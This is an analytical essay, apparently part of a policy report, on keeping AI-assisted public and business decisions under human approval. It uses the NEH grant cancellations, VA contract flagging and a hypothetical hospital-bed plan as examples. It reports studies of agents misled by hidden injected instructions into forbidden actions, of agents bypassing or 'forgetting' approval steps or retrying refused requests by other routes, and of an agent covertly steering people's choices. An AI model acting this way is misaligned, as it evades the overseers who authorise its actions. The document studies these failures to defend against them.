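In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million in total. Congress had given the NEH's chair the power to award grants, but the chair must normally wait for an expert council's advice. Two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, chose which grants to cancel. The federal court ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how they did it.

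NEH staff had already rated the grants for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE pair, Justin Fox, took grants that the staff had marked as unrelated and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI and told it to reply in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or read the applications. ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes as related to DEI. It also flagged discussions about Chinese American veterans, but not a similar programme for veterans in West Texas.

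The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". DOGE staff rejected his request, wrote the cancellation notices and sent them with his name at the bottom. McMahon called the signature a "fig leaf" and held that DOGE had made the decision without authority from Congress. She also ruled that the cancellations discriminated unconstitutionally by viewpoint and by characteristics such as race, religion and sex.

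DOGE would have lacked authority even with better software. The discrimination would still have been unlawful if McDonald, who had the authority, had chosen the grants himself. The government could not blame ChatGPT either, because McMahon held that AI classifications become the government's own when it adopts them. This supports Coglianese's view that people can remain accountable for what software produces, at least when a court can find out that they used it.

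The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more, including the evidence about ChatGPT, only after McMahon ruled the record incomplete. Researchers could not have known from their cancellation notices that a chatbot had helped choose which grants to cancel.

Earlier NEH chairs had accepted more than 90 per cent of the council's recommendations, but unlike McDonald, they knew how the experts had reached them and could say no. McDonald disagreed with some of DOGE's choices, but this did not change the outcome.

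ProPublica reported in June 2025 that DOGE had also used AI on contracts. One of its engineers had written a program for the Department of Veterans Affairs that used a language model to mark contracts as "munchable", or suitable for cancelling. The program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and it valued some contracts worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. If they did so properly, the program only made suggestions, but to judge this we would need to know how many suggestions the staff rejected, and why.

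### Ranking pipes in Flint

The search for lead pipes in Flint is a better example of AI helping to direct public works. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a model that used property records and the results of earlier digs to estimate how likely each home was to have a hazardous pipe. The city could then send crews first to the homes most likely to have one.

Flint's obligation to replace its pipes, and the funding for the work, came from a legal settlement rather than from the model. Residents and campaign groups had sued the city and state, and in March 2017 a federal court approved a settlement that required the city to replace lead and galvanised steel pipes at 18,000 homes within three years. The state agreed to provide up to $97 million. City officials and their contractors decided where to dig. After the city dropped the model, the campaigners went back to court, and in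 2019 the city agreed to use the model's predictions again.

The settlement made the ranking fairly easy to accept, because it promised a replacement to every household with a hazardous pipe. The model mainly affected who waited, whereas Boston's school timetable would have left some families with worse hours permanently. But waiting could still be harmful. Suppose one home has a 90 per cent chance of a lead pipe and houses a retired couple, and another has a 60 per cent chance and a baby who drinks formula made with tap water. A model that ranks only by the chance of finding lead sends the crew to the couple first, although lead is far more dangerous to the baby. Officials could give homes with young children priority, but they would have to decide how much extra digging to accept in return.

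## Institutional designs that keep execution under human control

The notices cancelling the humanities grants carried Michael McDonald's name, but he could not stop DOGE from sending them. A person's approval counts only if the organisation ensures that the decision cannot be carried out without it. Most designs that do this are older than AI, and each one takes time, costs money or gives up some of the benefit of a better plan.

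### Separating the proposer, the approver and the executor

Fama and Jensen's advice about companies also applies to software. One system drafts the plan, an authorised person approves it, and a different system or team carries it out. The drafting software has no password or connection to dispatch a crew or move money, so it can't carry out a faulty plan itself.

The mechanism that blocks unapproved actions has to be one the AI cannot override. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, advises organisations to enforce approval through system controls where possible, because an AI agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to seek approval. CISA (2026) and five other security agencies issued guidance on AI agents in May. According to CyberScoop, it calls for human sign-off on high-impact actions and says system designers, not the agent,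 should decide which actions count as high-impact.

Some experimental evidence supports a separate barrier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on simulated email, document and purchasing tasks that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead them. A separate program recorded what each agent did and blocked actions that broke the user's rules. For one agent, the program cut the share of cases that ended in a forbidden action from 43 to 5 per cent, but the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

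Separation requires more staff and more handovers. It also achieves little if one supplier writes the planning software, designs the approver's screen and runs the dispatch system.

### Permission for one exact plan

Suppose a supervisor approves a repair schedule at six o'clock, and by seven the software has revised it so that Area 6 waits three hours longer. If the approval covers "tonight's schedule", it also covers the revised version, which the supervisor never saw.

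*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security flaws involving approvals in real products. In 12, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval remained valid after someone changed a script, setting or policy it depended on. The flaws were chosen because they involved such failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

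Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a permission that covers one fully specified action and works once. In outline:

1. The software fixes every detail of the action, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.
2. A separate checker compares the action with the original instruction, the organisation's rules and the required evidence, which could include a person's approval.
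3. If everything is in order, the checker records its decision and what it was based on, and the system issues an execution grant.
4. Immediately before execution, the system checks that the action, rules and evidence are still the same.
5. Carrying out the action uses up the grant.

An unused grant expires at a set time, and someone can revoke it earlier. If the action changes, it needs a new decision. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a similar one-use permission that also lists what must stay the same. A hospital could then approve moving ten patients on condition that nobody else loses a bed.

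Execution grants have been proposed but not proven in practice. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, tested a small program for money transfers. It gave the expected result in all 49 prepared checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one success. They say these results do not show the design is ready for real use. A grant is also no proof that the evidence is true or the plan is good.

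The main practical difficulty is deciding which changes should require new approval. If approval of a repair schedule lapsed whenever demand moved by a megawatt, the schedule would never reach the crews, and the supervisor would get another request each time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that carrying out one approved decision may take several steps, so a new step need not require new approval if it stays within that decision's scope.

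### Limits, stages and delays

Limits on size and scope reduce the damage from a bad plan that everyone has approved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent that may place orders of up to $10,000 each. Two hundred such orders would commit $2 million, so the agent also needs a limit on the total. Knight Capital's losses show why a limit must block orders, not just report them. But a good plan that exceeds the limit has to wait for someone to approve an exception.

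Staged execution divides a plan into parts with a stopping point after each. A bank could make 5 per cent of the planned loans, look at who received them, and continue only if a named person agreed. The process must stop unless that person acts, because otherwise the rest of the plan could go ahead without anyone approving it. IMDA recommends introducing AI agents gradually because tests cannot anticipate everything. But stages help only if problems appear before the next stage begins. The bank could notice within a week that its software had refused nearly everyone in one district, but borrowers might not default for years.

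A delay between approval and an irreversible step gives people who were not consulted time to object. Boston's families could stop the school timetable because the district had published it before it took effect. The delay has to be longer than the time people need to react. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours, so a one-hour delay would have been too short.

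### Two independent approvers

If one reviewer misses half of all bad plans and a second independently misses half, only a quarter get past both. But if both rely on the same faulty summary, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Requiring both to approve also blocks more good plans. If each independently rejects 5 per cent of good plans, nearly 10 per cent will be rejected overall. A second approver is therefore worth having mainly when a bad plan would do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

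The EU AI Act's two-person rule for remote identification shows that legislators value a second opinion. It is not evidence of how many errors the second person catches, which depends on how independent the two people's judgements are. Hill notes that different AI systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing, and human reviewers can do the same. An organisation can reduce this risk by having the two approvers report to different managers, use different sources and decide before seeing each other's answers.

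### Better information for the approver

A supervisor who sees several plans, with the cost and longest blackout under each, can choose between aims instead of only accepting or refusing one plan. The software can still influence the choice through the options it offers. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it is a good reason to get at least one alternative from outside the proposing system. Preparing real alternatives takes time, and a weak one added as a formality would only make the favoured plan look better.

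The approver also needs facts that the proposing system did not supply. In the main experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an AI agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions, often in ways that were hard to see. For example, one user had allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent proposed sending an ordinary-looking file containing the full invoices.

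| What the volunteers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and an independent log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the two fuller versions was small enough to be due to chance. Both were also much more tiring than the short description. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so trained staff might do better, or worse by the end of a long shift.

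An independent log can show what the software did, but not local facts, such as forty nursing-home residents sleeping in a school. Only someone who knows the place can supply such facts, so a utility could have the supervisor phone each district before approving a long blackout. The supervisor doesn't need a long report, because, as Hill observes, length can bury the assumptions, doubts and dissent behind a recommendation that a short summary can preserve.

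### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Logged reasons help an organisation distinguish useful overrides from harmful ones. IMDA suggests that people write down their reasons before they approve or reject a high-risk action. If only overrides required an explanation, agreeing with the AI would be easier than overriding it. The reasons must be specific enough to check. A reviewer can check a reason such as "Two beds on Ward 4 have no nurse tonight", but not the code "Other", which American organ coordinators could use to skip patients. Writing reasons takes a few minutes per decision, and busy people may start to paste in stock phrases.

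An appeal can correct mistakes that neither the software nor the approver could have seen, but it has to reach someone who can change the decision before the harm is permanent. When the resource is scarce, a successful appeal takes it from someone else unless the organisation keeps some in reserve. A hospital that kept 2 of its 60 beds for appeals would avoid that problem but would sometimes have empty beds while patients waited. Successful appeals can also leave a faulty method in place. In the Robodebt case, the tribunal set aside individual debts for years while the department kept using the same unlawful method. Someone should therefore have to investigate the method whenever several appeals succeed for the same reason.

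An expiry date stops a permission from outlasting the circumstances that justified it. Renewing the permission takes work, and a lapse during a crisis could cause harm, so the date should fall in a quiet season if possible.

### A drilled fallback

If there is no other way to run a service, an approver who refuses the AI's plan may leave people without it. Staff also need to keep the skills to run the fallback. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, makes preserving people's practical abilities one of five conditions for legitimate delegation, because people who repeatedly delegate a task may lose the skills they need to supervise it.

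In a drill, staff run the service without the AI system for a shift and record how long the changeover takes and how much worse the results are. Utilities already practise manual power cuts this way. If the AI's plans are better, a live drill makes the service worse for the people who use it, so a hospital might do most of its practice on past cases and run live drills only on quiet days.

Switching off the software may also leave its earlier instructions in force. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* describes how withdrawing an approval can cancel permissions that the system has issued but not yet used. A drill should also test whether earlier instructions are cancelled, since an ambulance that left ten minutes ago may still be following a withdrawn plan.

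### Measuring which decisions people keep

Organisations can lose control gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety group Apollo Research, see this happening at leading AI companies, whose own agents now do much of their research. They say people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a new model, but they expect the companies to start delegating these soon.

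One proposal is for companies to tell governments which decisions they reserve for people, what share of deliberately flawed AI proposals those people override, and every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. Companies would also report how much computing power their agents can use for experiments without approval. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

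Testing reviewers with deliberate errors has precedents in other fields. American airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to X-ray displays to measure how often screeners notice them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers perform. These measures, like execution grants, are a proposal rather than proven practice. A company could also score well by reserving only a few easy decisions for humans, so the list of reserved decisions needs as much scrutiny as the scores.

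A hospital or utility could publish the same three measures. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* argues that the process itself should reserve some decisions for people, however capable the AI becomes, because people who watch a reliable system tend to stop noticing its errors. In its example of text analysis, a person must check the categories before the software applies them.

### Matching the design to the decision

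Most services could not function if they used every design for every decision. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles the safest 60 per cent, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. People handle the riskiest 10 per cent without the agent.

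Password resets rarely involve a conflict of values, but allocation decisions often do. A rule for them could look like this:

1. If nobody could understand the case before the harm occurred, let the system act on rules and limits that the competent body approved in advance, and review the result afterwards.
2. If there is time and a mistake would be irreversible, require a person to approve the exact plan, and put a delay or stopping point before the irreversible step.
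3. If the plan affects many people at once, add a limit on the total, carry it out in stages, and consider a second approver.
4. If the plan puts one group's claims ahead of another's, have the competent body choose between several plans or adopt a rule, and let those who lose out appeal.
5. In other cases, use a standing authorisation that meets the conditions already described, and check a sample.

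Every case needs a fallback. When a decision is both urgent and contested, the body has to settle the conflict of values beforehand, because nobody will have time during the emergency.

| Decision | Can people reverse it? | Time available | Who is affected | Conflict of values | Suitable designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating power cut | Usually, but not for someone whose medical equipment fails | Minutes to hours | Thousands of households | High if some areas wait much longer | Limit on the longest blackout, approval of each new rotation, phone line for urgent cases, drilled manual rota |
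| Organ offer | Not after the transplant | Under an hour | One recipient and everyone passed over | High | Public ranking rule, surgeon's approval of the match, logged reasons for skipping anyone, appeal to a panel before an organ arrives |
| Large loan portfolio | Slowly and at a loss | Days or weeks | Applicants, shareholders and perhaps depositors | Moderate | Limits on total lending and on each industry, staged release, second approval from risk staff, appeal for refused applicants, expiry date |
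| Flood barrier | The gate can reopen, but a flood cannot be undone | Minutes to hours | A whole town | None if closing harms nobody, very high if it floods a village | Automatic closure at a set water level, public decision in advance on whom to protect, two approvers for any departure if time allows, drilled manual closure |

Inaction is not always the safe default when nobody answers a request for authorisation. A flood barrier should close if nobody has answered when the water reaches the set level, but a bank should not lend if nobody answers.

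### A hospital-bed plan in an epidemic

In a hypothetical region with five hospitals, an epidemic is in its second month. The main city hospital is full, but the smaller ones have some free intensive-care beds. Each morning, software proposes which patients to move and which planned heart operations to postpone. Moving a very ill patient is risky, and a heart patient whose operation is postponed may die.

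The regional health authority's board has already met in public to set the rules. The plan must aim for the fewest expected deaths among all patients, including those waiting for heart surgery. It may not take a bed from anyone who still needs it or move more than 15 people a day. If the forecasts show no clear difference in expected deaths between two plans, the approvers may choose the one with fewer transfers. The board's authorisation lasts 30 days.

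The software can read bed records but has no access to the systems that book beds and ambulances. The region's duty medical director and an intensive-care consultant from outside the region must both approve the plan before a transfer centre carries it out. The centre's staff practised the fallback before the epidemic. It leaves existing patients where they are, sends new ones to the nearest hospital with a staffed bed and postpones operations when beds run out.

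At six in the morning, the software produces two plans. A separate team estimates what the fallback would do.

| Plan | Patients moved | Operations postponed | Expected deaths over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| Fallback | 0 | 20 | 45 |

The day then proceeds as follows:

1. **6.15.** The transfer centre phones the nurse in charge at each hospital. One says that two of the beds in Plan A have no nurse tonight, which the bed records do not show. The software redrafts the plan with ten transfers and ten postponed operations.
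2. **7.00.** The director and the consultant receive the new Plan A, Plan B and the fallback, along with the nurses' reports. They decide separately and write down their reasons. A difference of one expected death is well within the forecasts' margin of error, so either could reasonably prefer Plan B. Both choose the new Plan A because several heart patients are getting worse.
3. **7.30.** The booking system issues ten single-use permissions, each naming a patient, a bed and a destination. They expire at noon. If someone else needs one of the beds first, the permission for that transfer lapses.
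4. **8.00.** The centre tells the patients, their families and the doctors treating them. Any of them can object to an on-call doctor who had no part in the plan, and surgeons can object to a postponed operation. That doctor has an hour to decide, and the patient's place stays reserved in the meantime.
5. **9.00.** Four ambulances leave, after a doctor has confirmed that each patient is fit to travel. The other six wait until the director has checked that the first four arrived safely and that the receiving wards can cope.

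If either approver refuses Plan A, the centre asks whether both will accept Plan B. If they won't, it uses the fallback for the day. The software is not allowed to keep submitting slightly different versions until the approvers give in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI agents do, describes someone who refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it try another approach and was unsure whether it still respected the limit.

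If an approver has not answered by 7.30, the centre calls a named deputy. If the deputy has not answered by 7.45, the centre treats the silence as a refusal and starts the fallback. IMDA similarly recommends denying an action when the human supervisor is unreachable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user does not respond. A pause would be dangerous here because patients keep arriving, so the fallback must keep finding them beds. Doctors can still order an emergency transfer at any time, as they could before the epidemic.

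Each week, a panel with a doctor from another region, a statistician and a patients' representative compares the results with the forecasts and reads the reasons for approvals, refusals and appeals. It also asks outside doctors to judge a sample of rejected plans without knowing who rejected them. The panel reports publicly to the board. After 30 days, the region returns to the fallback unless the board votes to continue.

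This procedure takes three hours from the first draft to the first ambulance, and patients could die from the delay if the epidemic suddenly worsened. The board could prepare for that by authorising the centre in advance to move up to three patients a night under a simple published rule.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about AI agents working with people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. Without it, some users would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

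Many products let users click "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that each click permanently extends what the agent may do without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. If a utility stopped asking its supervisor about certain schedules because she always approved them, it might be relying on approvals she gave only because she was exhausted.

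The usual remedy is to ask for human approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This approach works only if the filter classifies actions correctly.

Asking for approval less often may not be enough to prevent agents from overreaching. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a system in which people wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. These people received fewer requests about actions that went too far than users of the other systems, but approved more of those actions. Under these rules, the agents carried out 148 such actions, 133 of which users had personally approved. Perhaps people who have written the rules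 feel that they have already made the main decision.

For allocation, it probably helps more to ask for approval of the whole plan. In the hospital example, the approvers make one decision each morning, with the alternatives in front of them, instead of answering ten separate transfer requests. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly people respond and how often they override the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that attackers may wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A sudden rise in requests should therefore prompt an investigation, not just the addition of more reviewers.

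### Capture, competition and emergencies

Approvers may come to serve the interests of the organisations they are supposed to check. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, warn that companies that supply and update an agency's digital tools can gain partial control over what the agency sees. Adding more checks may make this worse, because each one gives an advantage to those who can afford lawyers and experts.

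In the hospital example, the second approver works outside the region, and the phone calls to nurses do not depend on the software's supplier. Someone other than the medical director should also appoint the panel's members. These arrangements make capture harder but cannot prevent it if the same minister can dismiss everyone involved. Preventing it in that case would require a court or legislature able to overrule the minister.

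Competition also puts pressure on firms to drop human approval. Suppose software takes eight hours to prepare a loan portfolio and people take two hours to approve it. If the software becomes four times faster, the total falls from ten hours to four, and approval takes half of that. As the software gets faster, dropping approval saves the bank a larger share of the total time. Pistillo and colleagues see the same incentive at AI companies, and cite a report by Anthropic that about 80 per cent of the time in sessions with its AI model Claude is spent waiting for a human.

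A law requiring every lender to keep the human check would remove most of the advantage of dropping it, though lending may then move abroad. Public disclosure of overrides and of decisions reserved for humans is a weaker measure, but it would at least let customers and regulators see which banks had dropped the check. Regional health authorities and local electricity networks face less pressure to drop it because they rarely lose customers to faster rivals. Tight budgets are probably a greater threat to their checks than competition is.

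In an emergency, requests may also arrive faster than people can answer them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers could examine 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. Reviewers might work faster in a crisis, but hardly the hundred times faster needed to clear it in a week. Cohen and colleagues point out that public bodies also lose legitimacy when they fail to act against harm, so a health authority can't justify a preventable death by saying that it was waiting for authorisation.

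Having different people carry out checks at the same time would avoid some of the delay. Five ten-minute checks would then take ten minutes instead of 50. For the delay that remains, the authority needs emergency powers that it has written and rehearsed beforehand, with a limit on their size, a named person who can invoke them and an early expiry. Officials may keep declaring emergencies to avoid the normal checks. Requiring the board to approve any extension beyond 48 hours would make this harder, as long as the hospitals could return to the ordinary procedure if the board refused.
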